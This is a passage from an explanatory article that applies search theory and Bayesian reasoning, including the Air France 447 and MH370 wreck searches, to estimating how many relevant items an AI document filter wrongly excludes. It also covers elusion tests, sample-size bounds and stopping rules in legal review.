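The filter in the example processes all 100,000 items and still misses 50 relevant ones. A document collection has no geography, so there is no track length or area from which to calculate search coverage. Lateral range has no exact equivalent either. A tester could plot recall against a measurable property that affects difficulty, such as scan resolution, but would have to find the right property for each task, and recall might not fall smoothly as items got harder.

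There is also no physical law connecting a filter's effort to its chance of detection. The random search formula works because each new piece of track gives the searcher an independent chance of finding the target. If a second run of the filter were independent of the first, it would miss only 5% of the 50 items the first run missed, leaving two or three. But the same software with the same settings will often repeat its answers, in which case all 50 stay missing. More computing time might help if the filter used it to read each item more carefully, but no formula predicts how much, so a tester has to measure it.

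People walking past a dummy glimpse it many times from different angles, whereas a filter may look at each item only once. Forrest describes how this difference can undermine a laboratory test. A sonar operator who must decide after every look will have one detection rate in the laboratory, but at sea the operator can wait for several looks before deciding, so the laboratory rate no longer applies. A filter that makes one decision per item is easier to test realistically, because the tester can run it exactly as its users do. But if the filter fails to recognize an item the first time, it won't look at that item again.

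For the same reason, a filter test needs more distinct targets than a field trial. The 434 results for orange and white dummies at Lansdowne came from 31 people who each had 14 chances. Running a filter 31 times on the same 14 documents might produce the same 14 results each time.

Finally, search models often ignore the time that searchers spend on false alarms. That may be reasonable when a crew rarely mistakes a wave for a life raft, but 9,050 of the 10,000 items that the example filter passes on are irrelevant. A recall figure means little without the number of items users must review, because a filter could achieve 100% recall by passing on everything, which would save them no work.

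## What a failed search proves and when to search the same place again

When a team searches a wood and finds nobody, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the missing hiker is there after all. It needs the chance that the hiker was in the wood before the search (the *prior*, p) and the probability of detection (d):

chance the target is still there = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

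Suppose the prior is 60% and the probability of detection is 80%. In 100 such searches, the hiker would be in the wood 60 times, and the team would find him 48 times and miss him 12 times. The other 40 times he would be somewhere else. The team would fail to find him 52 times, and in 12 of those cases, or 23%, he would be in the wood.

If the planner had been 95% sure that the hiker was in the wood, the chance that the hiker was there would still be 79% after the same failed search. When a search of the obvious place fails, the most likely explanation may be that the searchers missed something.

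The same arithmetic works for a filter. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that a collection contains a memo approving a certain payment, and the filter returns none. If the filter finds 99% of such memos, the chance that the excluded documents contain one is 1.5%. If it finds only 59%, as the earlier filter did with unfamiliar items, the chance is 38%. A lawyer who uses the filter's overall recall of 95% would get 7%, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

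### Which place to search next

After a failed look, a searcher can try the same place again or go elsewhere. Search theorists study this choice with a target in one of several boxes. Each look in a box has a cost (c), and each has a fixed *overlook probability* (b), the chance that it fails even though the target is there. If the searcher has already looked in a box k times, the value of another look is:

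p × bᵏ × (1 − b) ÷ c

The first part, p × bᵏ, is the chance that the target is in the box and escaped every look so far. Multiplying by 1 − b gives the chance that the next look finds it, and dividing by c gives the chance of success per hour or per dollar. The searcher should always choose the box where this last figure is highest.

Suppose box A has a prior of 0.7 and an overlook probability of 0.4, box B has a prior of 0.3 and an overlook probability of 0.2, and every look takes the same effort.

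| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a first look | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Value of a second look | 0.168 | 0.048 |
| Value of a third look | 0.067 | 0.010 |

The searcher looks in order of these values, highest first, which gives A, B, A, A. A gets a second look before B does, even though a look in A is twice as likely to miss a target that is there. After one failed look in each box, the chance that the target is in A is 82%, higher than before the search began. A searcher who stopped after one look in each box would have a 34% chance of missing the target. One more look in A would cut that to 17%.

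Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the rule to Blackwell, whose solution Matula reported in 1964, and to Black, who found it independently in 1965. Black proved it by drawing each look as a step, as wide as the time it takes and as tall as its chance of success. The average time to find the target depends on the area above the staircase, which is smallest when the steepest steps come first. A searcher can always take them in that order, because each further look in a box makes a less steep step than the one before. In 1957, Bellman had solved the easier case in which a look in the right box always finds the target. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, note that the rule also solves a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

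The rule ignores the time it takes to move between places. In *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that has limited time and must travel from place to place. They prove that at least one best plan makes all its looks at each place in a single visit. The order of the looks doesn't affect the total chance of success, so going back only wastes travel time.

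The rule also depends on the searcher's priors, which may be wrong. If the target is in B, searching in the order A, B, A has an 80% chance of finding it, while B, B, A has a 96% chance. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves that a plan can be optimal under the searcher's priors and still be less likely than another plan to find the actual target. With unlimited searching, the chance of finding the target approaches 100%, but only if the searcher gave its true location a nonzero probability at the start.

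Finally, the rule treats each look as independent of earlier ones. Searchers often can't count on this, as the hunt for a lost airliner showed.

### The search for Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared in a storm over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, worked out from the plane's last messages that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last known position. That left a circle of about 17,000 km² to search, in water about 14,000 feet deep.

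Four searches failed. In July 2010 the BEA asked for a map showing how likely the wreck was to be in each part of the circle. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they made it. Their prior combined three scenarios:

- The wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle (35%).
- The wreck was probably near the last known position (35%). In nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising height, every plane had come down within 20 nautical miles of the point where the emergency began.
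- The wreck was where winds and currents could have picked up the bodies that ships later recovered (30%). This scenario got less weight because the currents were very uncertain.

The team drew 75,000 random points from this prior. For each failed search, it then used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of every point where that search might have detected the wreck.

| Failed search | What the searchers hoped to detect | Assumed chance of a miss in the area searched |
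|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships, 1–6 June 2009 | Floating debris and bodies | At least 70% |
| Listening equipment, June–July 2009 | Sound from the flight recorders' beacons | 23% |
| Side-looking sonar, August 2009 | Wreckage on the seabed | 10% |
| Side-looking sonar, April–May 2010 | Wreckage on the seabed | 10% |

The 70% was the chance the team allowed that the surface search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. The team had first treated every leg of every flight as an independent chance to spot debris, but on that assumption almost six days without a sighting seemed unlikely. With the allowance, the chance of having missed debris at any spot was at least 70%, however many planes had flown over it.

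Each of the plane's two flight recorders carried a beacon that was supposed to emit sound on contact with water, and two ships listened for 31 days. Stone and colleagues estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 m had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon. They went no higher because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in earlier searches. Each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. The ships therefore had a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, but only a 72% chance if they sat so close together that they would survive or fail together. The team gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an overall chance of 77%.

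On the resulting map, the places where the ships had listened were much less likely to hold the wreck than before. But the team still doubted the beacons, so it drew an alternative map on the assumption that both had failed. The BEA published the analysis in January 2011 and began its next search near the center of the circle. It found the wreck on 3 April, after one week, in an area where the ships had listened thoroughly nearly two years earlier. The alternative map had shown a high probability of finding the wreck there. When the BEA later recovered a recorder with its beacon attached and connected the beacon to a fully charged battery, the beacon made no sound.

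Stone and colleagues argue that the failure to use Bayesian methods in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. But that search began in a rectangle that drift experts had recommended as a 95% confidence zone, and the statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion*, asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the same information would have led anywhere else. He credits the discovery to the people who used the method and kept an open mind about the beacons. Had they assumed that the wreck couldn't be in an area already searched, they would not have found it, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

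### How one fault can defeat two detectors

The crash probably disabled both beacons. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes several looks or several detectors miss the same target. Putting a beacon on each of an aircraft's two recorders protects against a single faulty beacon, but much less against an impact violent enough to break both.

By the team's figures, both beacons would be dead 4% of the time if they failed independently and 20% of the time if they always failed together. Weighting the two cases as the team did gives 16%. If a ship then passes within range of the wreck and detects nothing, there is a 70% chance (0.16 ÷ 0.23) that both beacons are dead and a 30% chance that at least one was working and the ship missed it.

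A second pass would then add little. If the two passes were independent, they would both miss only 5% of the time (0.23 × 0.23). But beacons that were dead on the first pass are still dead on the second, so the real figure is about 17%, and no number of passes could bring it below 16%. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying the chance of a miss by 0.23 for every track that came within range, which would have made any spot near two tracks look better searched than it was. The alternative map made up for this, although the team says it should have handled beacon failure and location in a single calculation.

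Sonar does not depend on beacons, so it could have found the wreck in 2009. But that August the BEA used it south of the last known position, partly because nobody had searched there before. The unsearched area seemed the better choice only because the beacon search appeared to have covered the rest.

### What "eliminated" meant in the search for MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Pieces of it have washed up around the Indian Ocean, but nobody has found the main wreckage. Satellite data place its last transmissions somewhere along a curve known as the 7th arc. From October 2014 to January 2017, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led a sonar search of more than 120,000 km² of seabed near this curve. Its report, *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), describes the area as "searched and eliminated with a high degree of confidence".

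The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence from the beacon search, because sonar picks up echoes from wreckage whether or not any of the aircraft's equipment still works. According to ATSB's *MH370* (2016), a review by outside experts and investigators, every vessel first had to detect five targets that the searchers had placed on the seabed. Sonar of this kind has a blind spot directly below the vehicle, so the vehicles carried another instrument to cover that strip. Analysts on the ships, in Australia and in the United States all checked the images. The search also found four shipwrecks, which shows that the equipment could detect wreckage in the real search area.

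Even so, the ATSB allowed for a miss. It put its chance of detecting the debris at over 95% where the sonar data were good, about 70% where rough terrain could hide wreckage, and zero where there were gaps in the data. In the main search zone in late 2016, rough terrain made up 0.98% of the area and gaps 0.19%. If the plane was equally likely to be anywhere in that zone, and the good data had exactly a 95% chance of showing it, this 1.2% of the seabed would hold 9% of the remaining probability after the search failed. If the good data had a 99% chance, it would hold a third.

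The searchers went back to some of these places, sending an autonomous underwater vehicle into the gaps. They chose the order by the size of each gap, its distance from the 7th arc and the travel time between gaps. This order is close to what the revisit rule recommends, with an allowance for travel.

The failed search also changed what analysts believed about the flight. They had at first treated five autopilot modes as equally likely. Two of them generally took the plane to the southern end of the search area, and when nothing turned up there, the other three became more likely. That change and a study of how the debris had drifted suggested the plane was farther north, and the 2016 review recommended searching another 25,000 km².

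To make the map for that recommendation, the analysts removed the searched areas instead of leaving them a small probability. This makes little difference while better places remain to be searched, but it can matter after further failures. Suppose the plane has an 80% chance of being in one zone and a 20% chance of being in another. If a search of the first zone has a 95% chance of detecting the plane when it is there, and finds nothing, that zone's probability falls to 17%. An equally good failed search of the second zone returns the first zone's probability to 80%. Lidbetter describes this reset for boxes with equal detection probabilities. If planners had deleted the first zone from their map, its probability would have stayed at zero.

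In December 2021 the engineer Richard Godfrey used records of weak radio signals to suggest a crash site inside the area already searched. The ATSB asked Geoscience Australia, a government agency, to re-examine the stored sonar images within 40 nautical miles of the site. Geoscience Australia's *MH370 Data Review* (2022) lists 11 objects that nobody had analyzed during the original search. Eight were probably geological and three possibly man-made, but an outside expert judged that none was likely to come from an aircraft debris field. Geoscience Australia concluded that the images it reviewed were "highly unlikely" to contain such a field.

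Those images covered only 29% of the 17,000 km² the ATSB had asked about, although they included nearly everything within 10 nautical miles of the proposed site. For the rest, the agency had coarse data from ships' sonar, had no data, or couldn't access the images the company Ocean Infinity had made in 2018. Re-reading stored images can correct an analyst's oversight, but it can't reveal anything the sonar failed to record.

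The new analysts, like the old ones, knew how the wreckage of Air France 447 looked on sonar and expected a scatter of highly reflective debris. Geoscience Australia did not treat the three possibly man-made objects as aircraft debris, because each lay alone. This was reasonable, since debris from a crash typically covers an area larger than 200 m by 200 m. But if MH370's wreckage looks very different, both groups could have missed it for the same reason.

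The latest claim is weaker because it rests on an unfinished search. Ocean Infinity started another search in 2025, under a contract that pays $70 million only if it finds the wreckage. AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reports that it ended in January 2026 without a find. The agreed area was about 15,000 km², according to Inquisitr's *MH370 search resumes more than 12 years after plane vanished* (2026), but the company had sent its main search equipment to other commercial jobs before finishing. Associated Press' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) puts the area still unsearched in June at 7,428.54 km², about half of the total, so the failure is evidence only about the half that was searched. Ocean Infinity resumed work on 6 December 2026. *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*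 (Edwards, 2026) notes that the government's announcement gave no coordinates, so readers can't use it to work out which parts of the map to revise.

### What makes a second look independent

If people distrust an AI filter's exclusions, the revisit rule supports running it again only to the extent that the runs are independent.

In the running example, 40 of the 50 false exclusions use an older vocabulary. Suppose that the filter never recognizes those 40, and that the other 10 are borderline items that it drops about half the time. A second run would find about five of the 50, and a third would find two or three more, but no number of runs would find the 40. Repeated runs can recover items near the cut-off because the model's output varies randomly, but not items that the model consistently misjudges.

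The second run therefore has a 10% chance of finding an item that the first run missed, not 95%. In the lawyer's case, the chance that the missing memo is in the excluded pool is 7% after one run with 95% recall. A second failed run lowers that chance only to 6.3%, but the lawyer would calculate 0.4% by treating the runs as independent. The two runs would also agree on nearly all of the 90,000 exclusions, which might reassure the lawyer but would mostly show that the filter is consistent.

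A useful second search has to avoid whatever caused the first miss. If the software that converts scanned faxes into text has produced gibberish, a different model that reads the same gibberish will miss the same faxes, so the second model needs the page images. If the instructions define relevance too narrowly, even a human reader who follows them will repeat the filter's exclusions. Two models from different companies may also miss the same things if their developers trained them on similar material.

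A second filter's independence from the first can matter more than its overall accuracy. A second filter with only 70% recall might find 25 of the 50 items that the first one missed, five times as many as the first filter would find on a second run. A tester has to measure this on the items the first filter missed, because it can't be worked out from the two filters' overall recall. Comparing the two filters' results can also help estimate how many items both missed.

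### When to re-examine the excluded pool

The revisit rule can help here too if each part of the excluded pool counts as a box. Since a pool may hold many relevant items, the expected number of relevant items in each part replaces the prior. Another pass is worth considering when one of the quantities in the formula changes.

New evidence can raise the prior. A witness might mention a memo that nobody has seen, or several documents that passed the filter might refer to a report that isn't among them. The prior for the excluded pool also rises when searches elsewhere fail. If a lawyer is sure the memo exists but can't find it in the other archives, the excluded pool becomes a better place to look.

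A new model can lower the overlook probability only if it recognizes items that the old one missed. A better score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that it does. An updated model trained only on items the old filter let through may miss the same kinds of items. Falling prices also strengthen the case for searching again, since a search that was once too expensive may be worthwhile at a tenth of the price.

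Discovering a blind spot calls for a bigger correction. If an engineer learns that the filter never read the faxes properly, its earlier pass doesn't count as a search of them. The lawyer should reset their probability to what it would have been without that pass, as Stone and colleagues did when they drew the map that assumed the beacons were dead. The same applies when the definition of relevance changes. A filter that has looked only for contracts provides little evidence about whether the pool contains complaints.

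A second look can come too late if items can disappear, as when people in Tondo move away after a screening. Like the robot that does all its looks in one visit, a clinic might do better to take any second look before a patient goes home, provided that it uses a different test instead of rescoring the same X-ray.

Even strong reasons to search again rarely justify re-reading the whole pool. Suppose the 40 older-vocabulary items are among 3,000 dropped documents from before 1990, while the other 87,000 dropped documents contain only 10 relevant ones. A person who reads 60 documents an hour and recognizes 80% of the relevant ones would take 50 hours to read the older documents and would find 32 of the 40. Reading the rest would take 1,450 hours and find eight more. To decide what to re-read, the person in charge needs an estimate of how many relevant items each part contains.

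## Sampling the rejected items

The most direct way to estimate what a filter has wrongly dropped is to draw some of the dropped items at random and have someone judge them. This *audit sample* can put an upper bound on how many of all the dropped items were misses. Lawyers developed the method to check document searches and call it an *elusion test*.

### How an elusion test works

In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers mark some documents as relevant or not, and software learns from their decisions to rank the rest. In one common version, described in EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), the team then picks a cut-off and treats everything below it as irrelevant. Teams have often checked the software against a control set, a random sample of the whole collection that people label at the start. When relevant documents are rare, a useful control set has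 to be very large. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* gives this as one reason elusion tests are joining or replacing control sets.

A sound elusion test has five steps:

1. Freeze the filter. The auditor fixes the software, its instructions and its cut-off, saves the list of dropped items, and writes down the sample size and the result that will count as a pass. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a help page for legal review software, tells users to search for everything below the score threshold and save the search under the day's date.
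2. Draw items from the list at random.
3. Have a trusted checker judge each item without knowing what the filter decided.
4. Calculate the largest number of misses that is compatible with the result.
5. Follow the rule from step 1, which may mean accepting the exclusions, lowering the cut-off or searching part of the pool again.

The list of rejected items has to include what every stage of the process dropped. Legal teams often run a keyword search first, then ranking software, and then have people read what is left. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives an example in which the keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of those, and the readers recognize 75% of the relevant documents that reach them. Only 42% get through all three stages. An elusion test of the software's rejects would measure only the loss at the software stage.

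Grossman and Cormack also object to checkers knowing how someone coded a document earlier. They compare such checkers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answers from the questioner's behavior. A checker who knows that the filter rejected every item in the pile may lean toward agreeing with it, by an unknown amount. Mixing in some items that the filter passed helps prevent this.

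### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose the checker judges n items and finds no misses. If a share q of the excluded pool is relevant, the chance of n irrelevant draws in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance exactly 5%:

upper bound on the false omission rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples, the bound is very close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Both the bound and the shortcut assume that the checker is always right.

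In the running example, 300 clean draws give an upper bound of 0.99% on the miss rate, so the 90,000 dropped items could include about 894 misses. Readers found 950 relevant items among those the filter passed, so recall is at least 950 ÷ (950 + 894), or about 51%. With 3,000 clean draws, the upper bound falls to about 90 misses and the lower bound on recall rises to 91%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the pool's size and for drawing no item twice, lowers the 90 to 88.

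The pool can contain misses even if the sample has none. If the pool has 50 misses, a sample of 3,000 will contain none about 18% of the time. More often, it will contain one or two, which weakens the guarantee.

| Misses found in 3,000 draws | Chance of this result if the pool holds 50 misses | Upper bound on misses | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 90 | 91% |
| 1 | 32% | 142 | 87% |
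| 2 | 27% | 189 | 83% |

The filter's recall is 95%, but 3,000 draws cannot guarantee more than 91%, even if none turns up a miss. Guaranteeing 95% recall would take about 5,400 draws in a row without a miss, and a pool with 50 misses would produce such a run only about one time in 20.

### Why a limit on misses is not a limit on recall

The limit of 90 misses guarantees 91% recall only because readers found 950 relevant items. If they had found 100, the same audit would guarantee just 53%.

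If nobody has time to read everything the filter passed, the auditor can sample both pools. Suppose a checker finds 95 relevant items in a sample of 1,000 from the 10,000 passed items, and none in a sample of 3,000 dropped items. If the auditor splits the 5% allowance for error equally between the two samples, the passed items include at least 775 relevant ones and the dropped items include at most 111, so recall is at least 775 ÷ 886, or about 87%. That is slightly weaker than the 91% guarantee, but it takes 4,000 judgments instead of 13,000.

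Even when people read everything the software sends them, their decisions may be wrong. ACEDS describes a hypothetical review of five million documents in which a checker samples three groups.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Readers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
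| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

If the team sampled only the unread documents, it would estimate recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples, it would estimate 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The second estimate is lower mostly because the readers wrongly rejected so many documents.

The law firm Redgrave reported a similar real case in June 2026. An elusion sample put one review's recall at 100%, while an expert's blind check of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. The elusion sample correctly indicated that the software's discards contained few or no relevant documents. The missing documents were among those that contract reviewers had read and marked irrelevant. The earlier example, in which an elusion sample gave 91% recall instead of 55%, comes from *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024). ACEDS lists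 four more results from the same study, with overestimates of 16 to 29 percentage points.

The fuller design comes from a 2018 order that Grossman wrote as special master in an antitrust case over chicken prices. According to ACEDS, courts have since required it in cases about insulin prices and sexual assaults on Uber passengers, after defendants proposed to rely on elusion samples.

### How small an audit can be

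In July 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a lower limit on how many excluded items an audit must read to rule out m or more misses. The limit holds even if the auditor uses each judgment to choose the next item, stops at any time and reads every item the filter passed. It applies to any audit that wrongly rules out m or more misses at most, say, 5% of the time when the excluded pool holds that many, and correctly rules them out at least 95% of the time when the pool holds none. If a pool of N₀ items holds no misses, any such audit must read, on average, at least 0.9 × N₀ ÷ m of those items.

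To see why, suppose an auditor is checking a pool of N₀ items with no misses, and someone secretly makes m random items in it relevant. If the auditor reads T items, the chance of reading any of the m is at most m × T ÷ N₀. If the auditor reads none of them, every judgment is the same as in the clean pool, and so is the verdict. To avoid wrongly clearing the altered pool, the auditor has to read enough items to be likely to include at least one of the m.

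The table applies the limit to the running example and compares it with a plain random sample that finds no misses.

| Number of misses to rule out | Fewest readings for any audit, on average | Readings for a plain random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 810 | 2,656 |
| 10 or more | 8,100 | 23,298 |
| 1 or more | 81,000 | 85,500 |

With a reasonable amount of reading, a random sample can show that a filter has not lost hundreds of items. But if a single miss would be a disaster, the auditor has to read almost the whole pool, and the filter no longer saves any work. Grossman and Cormack similarly think that in legal practice, samples of the usual sizes may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

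The theorem applies to audits that must work wherever the misses are. An auditor who knows where a serious miss would be can read fewer documents. If a missing contract must date from before 1990, and the filter dropped only 3,000 documents from that period, the auditor needs to read 2,850 documents to rule it out instead of 85,500. That conclusion depends on the auditor being right about the date.

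### Using the filter's scores to choose the sample

Misses should be most common among items just below the cut-off, so an auditor may want to draw more of those. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes two review systems, S-CAL and AutoStop, that do this by making lower-ranked items less likely to be selected. To correct for the uneven sampling, each miss counts as the number of items it represents. If the auditor draws one in five items from a group, each miss found there counts as five.

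Suppose the auditor divides the excluded pool into the 10,000 items with the highest scores and the 80,000 with the lowest, then draws 2,000 from the high group and 1,000 from the low group. Each miss found in the high group counts as five, and each one found in the low group counts as 80. The table shows the standard error, which measures how far the estimated number of misses typically falls from the true 50.

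| Where the 50 misses are | Standard error, weighted sample | Standard error, uniform sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 in the high group, 2 in the low group | 19 | 38 |
| 10 in the high group, 40 in the low group | 57 | 38 |

If the scores are a good guide, weighting halves the error for the same number of readings. But the filter in the running example misses 40 relevant items because they use an older vocabulary, and it may well give them its lowest scores. The 1,000 draws from the low group would then include none of the 40 about 60% of the time. In those cases, the auditor would estimate roughly 10 misses, all in the high group, when there are 50. The remaining audits would often overestimate, since each miss found in the low group adds 80 to the estimated total. The estimates are right on average, but any single audit could be far off.

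Reporting an upper bound protects an auditor better than reporting the estimate against mistaking a lightly sampled group for a clean one. Even if the 1,000 draws from the low group turn up no misses, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of about 239 misses there. The method fails if some items have no chance of selection, for example because the auditor skips everything with a score near zero. Drawing more of the other items can't reveal what is among the skipped ones.

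### Deciding when to stop reading

Many legal teams and systematic reviewers read the documents that the software ranks highest, and the software learns from their decisions and re-ranks the rest. They repeat this until they decide to stop, rather than choosing a cut-off in advance. Whatever they haven't read becomes the excluded pool.

The simplest stopping rules are rules of thumb. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam mention one that ends the search after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. It is easy to follow but doesn't estimate recall. Even if those 50 had been drawn at random from the 90,000 dropped items, the dropped items could still include more than 5,000 relevant ones.

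Cormack and Grossman's *target method* does give a guarantee. Before the review, someone reads randomly drawn documents until 10 are relevant, and keeps those 10 secret. The team then reads in ranked order until it has found all 10. If it stopped with less than 70% of the relevant documents, all 10 targets would have to be among the first 70% of the relevant documents in the ranking. The chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the team can be more than 95% confident that it has found at least 70%. If 1% of the collection is relevant, someone has to read about 1,000 random documents to get the 10 targets.

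This guarantee also adds work because it makes the team read past its goal. On average, the last of 10 random targets lies 10/11 of the way through the relevant documents, so a team that needs 70% recall ends up with about 91%. The last relevant documents usually take the most reading to find. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, extend the method to samples of any size. They find that a larger sample reduces the total work in almost all scenarios, because the team can stop closer to its goal.

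### The number 2,399

Legal teams often use a sample of about 2,400 documents, whatever the size of the collection. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) traces this "odd fixation" to early elusion tests, which estimate the share of relevant documents in the unread pile. A sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. This habit is probably why the party in the dispute that Sidley described sampled almost 2,400 documents.

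A margin of two percentage points on 90,000 documents is 1,800 documents, almost twice the number of relevant items in the entire running example. The exact bound is much more useful. If none of the 2,399 sampled documents is relevant, the pool holds at most about 112 misses and recall is at least 89%. In a pool of 660,000, the same result would allow more than 800 misses.

The two-point margin also doesn't apply to recall. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

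The number has become part of a stopping rule. Under the "2399" rule, a team stops once it has read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. A team that had found 950 relevant documents would stop after reading 3,539. The rule does not depend on the size of the collection or the results of an elusion sample.

### Two ways to spoil an audit

The bounds above apply to a single test with a plan fixed in advance. They don't hold if an auditor repeats the test until the filter passes. Suppose a pool holds 100 misses. A sample of 3,000 would contain none of them only about 3% of the time, and that clean result would wrongly show that the pool holds no more than 90. But an auditor who throws away each failed sample and draws a new one has a 29% chance of getting a clean sample within ten attempts. Someone who hears only about the clean sample can't tell that earlier ones failed.

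A less obvious version of this is common in document review. Teams label a random sample in advance, check after each batch how much of it they have found, and stop as soon as the estimated recall reaches their goal. Lewis and colleagues prove that this stops too early on average, using an example in which every document is relevant and the recall goal is 50%. With a sample of 10 documents, the team stops when it finds the fifth. But 10 random documents divide the ranking into 11 gaps of equal average length, so the fifth is on average 5/11 of the way through, and recall averages only 45%. Because the team checks repeatedly, it tends to stop when chance has made the estimate too high. Waiting for one more document from the sample raises average recall to 55%. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, to half a percentage point with 100 documents.

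Tuning the filter on the audit sample also spoils the audit. Suppose the sample contains two misses, both about a product under its old name. An engineer adds the name to the filter's instructions, runs the filter on the same 3,000 items and finds no misses. The formula would now give an upper limit of 90 misses, but the engineer has fixed the two that the sample revealed, and the other 48 may still be there. The original audit supported a limit of 189.

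The repaired filter therefore needs a new sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a pass or fail result gives developers information about where the misses are. A team that expects to need two rounds can divide the 5% allowance for error between them in advance. A clean sample of 3,000 could then still leave up to 111 misses undetected in each round, instead of 90. A team choosing the best of ten cut-offs also needs a larger sample for each. To show that no more than 1% of an excluded pool is relevant takes 299 clean draws for one cut-off, but 528 per cut-off for ten.

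### An audit of rejected bug reports

Li, Sha and Chen (2026) followed most of the steps of a sound elusion test in *TensorBound*. To study a type of bug in the software that runs AI models, they used language models to screen 7,509 public bug reports and security records. The models kept 780 and rejected 6,729.

The team finalized its definitions and the models' decisions before drawing 600 of the rejected records at random. Two people judged each record without seeing the models' decisions or each other's. They agreed on 592 of the 600 and settled the rest by discussion. Four of the 600 were bugs of the right type, which suggests that the models had wrongly rejected about 45 in total, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111.

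The team had decided beforehand that the screening would pass if the audit showed that at least 95% of the rejections were correct. The estimate was 99.3%, so it passed. But only 264 of the 780 records that the models let through were relevant, so the estimated recall was 85.5%, with an interval from 70% to 95%. Li and colleagues report both figures, and the recall is much more informative. The pass mark was so lenient that the screening would have passed with 21 misses in the sample, which implies about 236 misses in the pool and a recall of 53%.

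The audit also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. The team drew its 600 records in three batches of 200, and the first batch contained no misses. If the team had stopped there, it might have estimated recall at 100%, although the exact bound would have allowed for up to about 100 misses and a recall as low as 73%.

### An audit of AI-labeled job postings

Missing relevant items does more harm when the missed items differ from the rest, as they did in *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026). Farahat had a small language model mark the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings, then compared the pay of remote and other jobs. Each remote job the model missed counted as an on-site job, although the model didn't hide any postings.

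When the model marked a posting as remote, it was right about 95% of the time, judging by the posting's text. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had listed as remote, and checking only the marked postings would not have revealed this. Because of the missed jobs, Farahat's estimate of the extra pay for remote work was nearly 40% too low.

Farahat treated the employers' listings as correct and fixed one kind of error at a time to find out which errors mattered. The table shows the results converted to percentages.

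| Labels used | Estimated extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|
| Employers' listings | 16% |
| The model's labels | 9% |
| The model's labels without its false alarms | 8% |
| The model's labels without its misses | 17% |
| The model's labels with the same number of misses, chosen at random | 14% |

Removing the misses eliminated the bias, but removing the false alarms made no real difference. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. More data wouldn't have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kinds of jobs.

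The employers' listings also contained errors. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly marked as remote, 86% were remote according to their own text. For about half of the remote jobs it missed, the text didn't include where the work took place, so no reader could have identified them from it. When the location field contained only "United States", the employer had nearly always listed the job as remote. A rule based on that field raised recall from 45% to 72%.

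For the audit, Farahat drew 650 postings from both the marked and the unmarked, grouped by how likely the model was to mark similar jobs. The usual formula for allocating a sample gives more readings to groups with more varied errors, so it would stop sampling any group in which a pilot had found no errors. Farahat instead used the rule of three to assume that such a group might still have an error rate of 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of its postings read in the pilot. This mattered because one reading in the largest unmarked group could stand for 300 postings.

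The readers did not see the salaries. In an earlier reading of 200 postings with the salaries visible, the reader's decisions about which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as in the blind reading. This suggests that seeing the salaries influenced the decisions, but it is not conclusive.

Farahat shows that when a category is rare and the errors are random, false alarms usually cause more of the bias than misses do. An auditor can find out which type of error causes more of the bias in a particular case by reading some of the unmarked items. Here, based on the first 350 readings, misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%.

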